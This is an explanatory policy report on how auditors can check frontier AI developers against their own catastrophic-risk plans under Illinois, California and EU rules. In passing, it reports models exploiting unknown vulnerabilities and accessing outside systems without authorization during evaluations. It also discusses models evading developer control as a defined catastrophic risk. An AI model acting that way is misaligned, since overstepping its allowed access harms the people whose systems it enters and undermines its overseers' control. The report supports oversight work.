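# Auditing frontier AI developers against their own safety plans when no agreed standard exists

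## Plans, audit criteria and the difference between keeping a plan and having a good one

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require the largest of these companies to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. From 2028, the Illinois law will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the main difference between the three laws.

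Nobody has settled how good a developer's safety plan must be or how an auditor should examine one. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. An auditor can therefore correctly determine whether a company followed its own plan without determining whether the plan would protect anyone.

### Which models and which risks

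The three states' laws share most of their definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the laws as one template. The original is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" must write a plan, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

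These laws define catastrophic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere does not count. The definition covers models that a company only stores or uses internally.

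Most everyday harms of AI fall outside this definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) separates harms with established evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The state laws concentrate on the second group. Evidence for these risks has since grown. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) points to models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Even so, auditors have no series of past catastrophes from which to calculate how often a given safeguard fails.

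### What a developer writes in its plan

The statutes call the plan a "frontier AI framework". Developers have no common format for it. Even so, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared the plans of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine elements that most of them share.

Most plans amount to if-then commitments. The developer describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 plan was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Nine of the twelve companies set thresholds.

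Developers run evaluations to learn whether a model is near a threshold. Some are question sets written by experts, and others are trials of how much the model helps a novice. Nine companies commit to when or how often they will test. Only seven commit to drawing out the model's full ability when they test, which matters because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

All twelve plans include safeguards for models that reach the threshold, such as limits on who may use them and measures to stop them from helping with dangerous requests. Eleven also cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. Nine companies state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

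The rest is governance: who approves a release, who reviews that decision, and how the company may change the plan. In April, for instance, Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review of the company's risk reports. Such changes are frequent. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, so an auditor has to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

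Plans with the same headings can differ greatly in content. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because it wants flexibility while the science develops, whereas xAI and the coding company Magic rely on numerical benchmarks. Cohere's plan is largely about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, with little on catastrophe. SB 53 requires a plan to address ten topics, similar to those on METR's list, but a developer complies by describing how it "approaches" each one.

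### How a company practice became a legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such plans in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans, and four more joined later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies that published plans after Anthropic did.

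California first tried to pass a much stricter law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required outside audits and created a state board to set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it targeted models by size regardless of how they were used and that it was not based on empirical analysis. He asked a group of experts for an alternative.

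Their report came out in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. In the bill's findings, legislators observed that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The legislators therefore made the practice binding by requiring each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan, but they left the content to the company. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". An earlier draft had required independent audits from 2030, but the bill's backers dropped that requirement in the final weeks in response to opposition. Illinois revived the idea in July 2026.

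The reasoning behind this arrangement is called "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers hold "the most holistic information" about what their models can do, while methods for evaluating models remain "nascent and ad hoc". A legislature that wrote a specific test into law in 2025 would probably have chosen a poor one and been stuck with it, but if it waited for better science, the harm could come first. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way around this dilemma, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the supporting evidence, government bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned.

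Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds, and in its letter to the committee contrasted disclosure with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since it would formalize what the company already did. But Anthropic also argued in the letter that companies in close competition may cut back their safety programs unless the law holds all of them to the same duty, and that argument does not depend on who makes it.

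Bommasani and colleagues raise the concern that a company with the best information may also have the strongest reasons to misuse it. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research and paid to spread doubt about them, and oil companies modeled global warming accurately but stressed uncertainty in public. Because of this history, the researchers want independent verification alongside disclosure.

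However, auditors need a standard to check against. The same report praises California's building code, which limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, a figure that emerged from long trial and error. An inspector can check it in a minute with a tape measure. No one has an equivalent figure for bioweapon evaluations. The science is young, which was a good reason to let developers write their own plans, but it also means that auditors have no outside measure of whether a plan is any good.

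### The parts of an audit

Audits of accounts, factories and AI companies have the same basic parts. A responsible party answers for some subject matter, such as a year's finances or a year's conduct. An auditor who is independent of that party gathers evidence, compares the subject matter with criteria and gives an opinion on whether it meets them. The opinion is for readers who need to know this but cannot check it themselves.

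The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how these parts apply to AI. The responsible party is the large developer, and the subject matter is its compliance with the law's planning and disclosure requirements. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. For evidence, the developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The opinion is a report that the lead auditor signs. Its readers are the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General and the public, who all receive a redacted version.

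Audits in Illinois are unusual because some of the criteria come from the developer being audited. In a financial audit, the accounting rules come from outside the company. The Illinois statute sets some criteria itself, such as the duty to publish a plan on the ten topics, but it also requires the developer to comply with its own plan. Suppose a company has committed in its plan to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor can compare the test dates with the release date, read the results and interview the staff who ran the tests. That is enough to decide whether the company kept its word, but not whether the test could have caught a dangerous model.

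A model evaluation, which people often confuse with an audit, measures what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit also covers the company, and may use evaluation results as one piece of evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even rigorous evaluations are insufficient on their own, because risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. For example, a model could pass every test and still be stored on a poorly secured server, or a manager could release it before anyone had read the results.

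An audit also differs from a certification, in which a certifier attests that a product or organization meets a fixed, published standard. Buyers commonly rely on the certificate without reading the reasoning behind it. The wording of the Illinois law could cause some confusion, because the lead auditor's signature is for "certifying the results of the audit". By signing, the auditor vouches for the findings about compliance, not for the safety of the developer's models.

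### Conformity and adequacy

Conformity and adequacy are separate judgments. Conformity means that the developer did what its plan says, which an auditor can largely establish from records and interviews. Adequacy means that the plan, if the developer kept it, would hold risk to an acceptable level. Judging adequacy requires knowing what the model can do, who might misuse it and how well the safeguards work. It also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which evidence about the company cannot settle.

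Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a frontier AI company's practices with its stated policies, with regulations and with industry best practice. An auditor who has only the company's plan can make only the first comparison.

A developer can keep or break its plan, and the plan can be good or bad, so there are four combinations. The examples below are invented, and all concern the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

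| | Adequate plan | Inadequate plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps it** | The plan requires demanding expert tests and proven safeguards before release. The company completes both, then releases the model. | The plan requires one multiple-choice biology quiz and allows release whatever the score. The company runs the quiz, files the score and releases the model. |
| **Developer breaks it** | The plan requires the same expert tests, but the company releases the model a week before they finish. | The plan requires only the quiz, and the company skips it. |

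An audit for conformity will catch both cases in the bottom row. The company that released its model early deviated from a good plan, and the auditor can describe and date that deviation. Even the company that skipped its quiz will have to explain why.

The company that ran the quiz is the troubling case because it did everything it had promised but learned little about the danger from the score. Bommasani and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams may be a poor proxy for what a model can do in real use. An honest auditor who checks only conformity will find no deviation, and a hurried reader may take the clean report as evidence that the model is safe. California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to developers that break their own plans, so it does not cover this case. If the company had replaced the quiz with a serious laboratory study, it would have been safer but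 would technically have broken its plan.

Checking conformity is still useful despite this weakness, because an excellent plan protects nobody if the company ignores it, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it does. They can, however, read the published plan. A biologist who sees that a company relies on a quiz can object in public, and the objection carries more weight once an auditor has confirmed that the quiz is all the company does. But this works only when the published plan includes the relevant details. Developers may redact their plans to protect trade secrets and security, and Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. When a plan's adequacy depends on those details, the biologist can't see them, and an auditor whose mandate covers only conformity has no duty to judge them.

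## What the laws and pledges tell the auditor to check

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. California has passed two laws about the people who do such audits but does not require anyone to undergo one. In September 2026, six companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. These texts differ in how far they let an auditor look beyond the company's own promises, so the auditor has to start from the exact wording.

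### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while industry trade groups opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

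The audit duty applies to the same large developers that must write a plan. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must retain an independent third party every year. The act does not set a deadline for finishing the audit or specify what period it should cover. The Illinois duty to follow a plan also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would have no record yet of whether the company had followed its plan. The first informative reports will probably appear in late 2028 or in 2029.

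Lawyers tend to summarize the audit as a check on compliance with the whole act, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) does. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted is narrower. The auditor checks "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10. Besides the duty to write, publish and comply with a plan, Section 10 requires a large developer to:

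- review the plan every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the plan.

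The audit does not cover other parts of the act, including the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor who learned that a company had punished an employee for speaking up would have found a violation of the act, but the audit clause would not require the auditor to report it. A company can bring such matters into the audit through its plan. Every plan must describe how the company responds to incidents, and if the plan commits the company to alerting the state within 48 hours, Section 10 obliges it to do so.

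The auditor checks the publication duties by comparing dates and documents with the statute. For example, a developer that changes its plan must publish a justification within 30 days. The auditor checks the duty to comply with the plan by comparing the developer's conduct with its own plan, so two developers could behave identically and only the one with the stricter plan would be in violation.

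### Whether the auditor may judge the plan itself

No clause in the act asks for an opinion on adequacy, but several come close.

A large developer must describe in its plan how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Suppose a company writes that its safety team reviews new standards each year and adopts those it finds useful. This appears to satisfy the clause even if the team has never adopted one. The auditor can confirm that the plan contains this description and that the yearly review took place, but can't find a violation just because the company passed over a good standard. If the company instead writes that it follows a particular named standard, its duty to comply with the plan makes that standard binding, and the auditor can test the company against it. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against naming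 a standard, since the first wording creates almost no legal exposure.

The act requires each plan to cover how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer does this review itself, and an auditor can check that it happened, who took part and whether the decision came after it. If the reviewers gave a poor reason for thinking their safeguards sufficient, that isn't obviously a deviation from the plan. The plan must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards are effective, but a company could answer that it rarely does.

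The ban on misleading statements can also lead an auditor to examine how well safeguards work. If a company publicly claims that its safeguards reliably stop a model from helping with biological weapons, an auditor checking Section 10 has reason to check whether they do. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company can also avoid violating the ban by claiming very little about its safeguards.

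The broadest clause concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff do what they should. The audit report must include a "detailed assessment" of them, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them real power. This requires the auditor to judge the quality of the controls. If a company kept to its plan all year by luck, with one overworked employee tracking every deadline, the auditor ought to report that. The clause probably doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards on a model are adequate. Its wording allows that reading, since the safeguards could themselves be called internal controls over catastrophic risk, but the neighboring clauses are all about compliance, and the auditor's recommendations concern the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". Levi and colleagues also read the clause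 as covering internal controls for compliance.

The statute sets only the minimum contents of the report, so an auditor may add that a plan looks weak. The obstacles are mainly practical. The developer chooses the auditor and negotiates the terms of the work, and the auditor is entitled only to materials "reasonably necessary" for the statutory task. The developer could therefore refuse to hand over evidence that bears only on the plan's adequacy. An auditor who wants to comment on the plan's quality will usually need the developer's cooperation.

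### Who may do the Illinois audit

The act contains no license, examination or register for auditors. The third party must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Read literally, this means the firm must have worked with such experts before, but no clause requires it to use one on the audit in question, although a firm that used none could hardly claim to be competent.

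The act's independence rules ban financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and forbid the developer to make payment depend on the result. The audit report must list the people who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. The act requires only disclosure of these personal conflicts, so it doesn't expressly bar an auditor who worked for the developer a year earlier. It also doesn't require developers to change auditors after some number of years.

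In askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, named two sets of likely candidates to do the audits: the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and a coalition of smaller research organizations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi. The accounting firms know how to audit but would have to bring in people who understand frontier models. The research organizations have those people but less practice in formal compliance work.

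The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for planning an audit of financial statements, collecting evidence and reporting the result. The legislators did not define the phrase for AI or assign an agency to define it. An auditor could borrow the accountants' rules, but they govern the auditor's own conduct and don't specify how demanding a bioweapons test should be or how securely a company should store model weights.

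NetChoice, a technology trade group, testified that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits, according to the blog anintent. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called the audit rules "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review.

The lack of a technical standard is less of an obstacle to the Illinois audit than NetChoice suggested, because the audit covers less than the phrase "AI safety audit" might suggest. Most of what it requires is checking conformity, and the existing professional rules on evidence, independence and documentation for audits of subjects other than accounts are enough for that. The critics are right that technical standards are missing and that the profession is not yet established, since nobody can yet point to a body of certified frontier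 AI auditors. The harder problem is telling a good auditor from a bad one, and the act lets the developer choose the auditor.

### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The company may make the auditor read its materials on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. The auditor's right of access covers "materials" but does not mention interviewing staff or testing a model. An auditor who needs to do either will have to negotiate for it or argue that the general wording covers it.

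In the report, the auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and explains the audit methods and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and release a redacted copy to the public and the state. The company makes the redactions, which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The act doesn't give even the Attorney General an automatic right to read the full report. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, because the act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests.

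A company that fails to have the audit done, or that breaks its own plan, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, although it could lead the Attorney General to the violation it describes. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Bad publicity from a critical report may well worry a company more than the fine. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

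### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

Neither SB 53, the California law that supplied the template, nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. Legislators removed an audit clause from the RAISE Act before it reached its final form. The Illinois requirement has "no analog" in either state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must still follow their plans in both states, but officials would have to learn of a violation in some other way, such as from an employee.

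California added two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Both define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. An audit of the controls a developer uses to comply with SB 53 would fit that definition, but a study of whether a particular model is dangerous would fit only if state law required the developer to have controls on that point.

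SB 813 creates a status for auditors called "independent verification organization" (IVO). California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status, and develop procedures for suspending or ending it, by January 1, 2028. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the metrics for doing so. Judging adequacy requires that expertise, and the law allows an IVO to keep its status without doing any compliance audits. But applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could assess the same model differently. No one has to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

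In an earlier 2026 version of the bill, a covered audit could be either a check on legal compliance or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" developed by a new state commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state-written standards, and with them California's most direct route to auditing adequacy. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change but still considered a California framework for IVOs premature. The weaker bill then passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law still requires the agency to convene working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report their findings to the legislature. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed against a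 standard identified under the law is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit to be on a state register. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires applicants to list any accreditations, describe their services in at most 500 words and submit an operating procedure that names the standards they apply. Applicants don't have to pass a test, and the state must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules.

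Those rules are more detailed than the ones in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the company. It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there during the audit. The team as a whole must have the expertise the audit needs, which closes the small gap in the Illinois wording. Licensed accountants can instead meet most of these requirements by following their profession's existing rules, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

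AB 1405 uses the company's own documents as the standard. The auditor must report whether the company "has implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope. Where appropriate, the auditor also describes measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. A particularly useful clause requires the report to state its limitations, including matters the auditor did not assess and gaps in the evidence or access. Illinois has no equally explicit rule, so a reader there would have to infer from the description of methods what the auditor did not see.

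The legislators recognized that the field may lack standards, so a registered auditor must follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill for this reason. In testimony reported by Citizen Portal, its representative argued that without objective standards for judging auditors, a register would encourage uneven work and "breed distrust". That criticism is fair if people might mistake the register for a license. But an auditor is easier to criticize when it must publish its procedures and put its limitations in writing, and such criticism may be how a young profession develops its standards.

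### Other states and Congress

Elsewhere, the law gives auditors less to check. Virginia has passed a law that orders a study, and Congress is considering several frontier AI bills but has enacted none.

The Illinois act lets a developer declare that it will follow future federal rules instead, if those rules meet certain conditions. One condition is that they require outside audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Oddly, the state's own audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents to the state. A federal audit might also examine adequacy more closely than Section 10 does, since it is hard to audit a risk assessment without asking whether it was any good. Much would depend on how Congress worded the requirement.

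### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The two-page document calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company runs internal controls on its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are working. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

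The auditor's task under the accord is closer to judging whether controls are adequate than any task in the Illinois act. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. If a model gets into somebody else's system, the control has failed, however well the company documented it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorization during evaluations. A control can also work as designed and still be too weak. A filter designed to block fifty dangerous phrases may catch all fifty every time and still miss others. The accord sets no outside measure of how strong a control should be, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

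The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027, by which date each company also aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. An auditor who starts on time may therefore arrive before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The auditor could then point out gaps early, but might also be tempted to help write the standards and then audit the company against them, the kind of self-review that AB 1405 will forbid in covered audits from 2029.

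The dates cover hiring, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. The reported terms also set no qualifications for auditors and don't require their findings to be published. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also relays a description of it as nonbinding. In *Fortune*, Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticized the accord for a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services and so stands to gain from stricter rules about who may provide them.

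These voluntary audits could still do much to shape the audits that Illinois will require. Auditors hired by the end of 2026 will have a year's head start on that requirement. The Illinois act obliges its auditors to follow "best practices", but few exist, so the practices auditors adopt in 2027 may come to define the term.

| Mandate | Who is audited | What the auditor checks | Who may audit | Access | What the auditor reports | Start |
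|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Section 10, including compliance with the company's own plan, and internal controls | A competent third party with no financial interest; no license | Materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | Signed report; the company publishes a redacted copy | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after qualifying |
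| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit duty | No rule | No rule | No audit report | None |
| California SB 813 | Volunteers only | Controls needed to comply with state law, or risks if an IVO assesses them | Any auditor; the state designates some as IVOs | No right of access | IVOs report yearly on their own methods | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who undergoes a covered AI audit; the law requires none | Controls needed to comply with state law, and adherence to internal protocols | Registered auditors only | No right of access; the auditor discloses gaps | Signed report to the company, with limitations | January 1, 2029 |
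| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Whether the company's controls work | An independent external auditor or evaluator | No reported terms | Reports to a board committee | Hiring by December 31, 2026 |

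## Which outside standards exist and how far each one reaches

To judge a plan itself, as well as whether the company followed it, an auditor needs a benchmark that the company did not write. A useful benchmark must apply to frontier models, be final and contain requirements that a company can fail. As of December 2026, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, but it lets each developer decide how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protection. Europe's formal standards are mostly unfinished and concern other uses of AI, and the US government's guidance is voluntary.

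### Harmonized standards and the presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually set general goals and leave the technical detail to standards. A harmonized standard is a technical specification that a recognized European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

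From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the law's requirements, so an auditor could work through the clauses without first having to interpret the law's general wording.

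In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards supporting the EU AI Act, then a bill. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU presentation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025. Most of the standards were late by either date.

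Only one harmonized standard under the act, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect as a harmonized standard on October 14, after the Commission published the reference.

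The committee has produced less than its document count suggests. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national standards portal, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents in July and 35 in development. But the published ones include technical reports, which don't set requirements, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and datasets were all still drafts.

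In July 2026, EU legislators amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the late standards as one of their reasons. The rules for high-risk AI systems had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. This gives the committee more time to finish the standards, and companies no longer face detailed legal duties without the standards meant to explain them.

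### Why the European standards miss frontier models

A company can fail EN 18286, because an auditor could find that a required procedure doesn't exist or that staff ignore it. The consumer group ANEC, which helped develop the standard, describes it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as turning legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified.

However, the standard is for providers of high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement as examples of where such systems operate. These applications have a defined purpose. The provider of a hiring tool knows roughly who will use it and what could go wrong, such as the tool rejecting qualified applicants, and can test for such failures.

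A general-purpose model isn't built for one use, and the catastrophic risks in the US state laws come from what the model can do, whoever uses it. A quality management system would help a developer run its tests for bioweapon risks on time and keep the results, but it wouldn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. If a frontier developer also sells a hiring tool, the high-risk rules will apply to that tool, but they won't help an auditor judge the underlying model.

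Finishing the remaining drafts won't close this gap, because the Commission asked for standards only on high-risk systems. As of October 2026, it had not requested standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, is for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts wrote for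 about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a plan, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. For each model, it must then identify and analyze the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and put safeguards in place. It must also report serious incidents and submit a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale, which has no counterpart in the US definition of catastrophic risk.

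Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, but following the Code creates no presumption of conformity. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect".

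The duties themselves bind signatories and non-signatories alike. They have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards.

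Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, call for tougher enforcement. They object that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### How much the Code leaves to the developer

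The Code's text has been final since July 2025, and the European Commission (2025) describes its safety chapter as setting out "concrete state-of-the-art practices". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But signatories have to supply much of the content themselves. METR's (2025) template for a plan, based mainly on this chapter, combines example language with placeholder sections for a company to complete. Two of the Code's measures, on acceptable risk and on security, leave much for signatories to decide.

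Measure 4.1 concerns acceptable risk. For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers and justify why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as a test that failed to draw out the model's full ability.

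A company can fail parts of Measure 4.1, for example if its plan has no tier for cyberattacks or its model has already passed the highest tier. But suppose one company sets its next biological tier at the point where a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another sets it at the point where a model can design a new pathogen without human help. If both define these abilities measurably and neither model has reached them, both companies meet the formal conditions. The second company could release a far more dangerous model before its plan called for stronger safeguards, and the measure contains no figure that would rule this out.

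The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, so an auditor who objected to the second company's tier would have to rely on that word. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what providers of these models accept as best. The auditor could therefore point to stricter tiers at other companies, but that argument fails if every company is lenient. The Code also requires the plan to be state of the art, defined as going beyond best practice, so the auditor could cite published research too. These are reasonable grounds for criticism, but two competent auditors could disagree about them.

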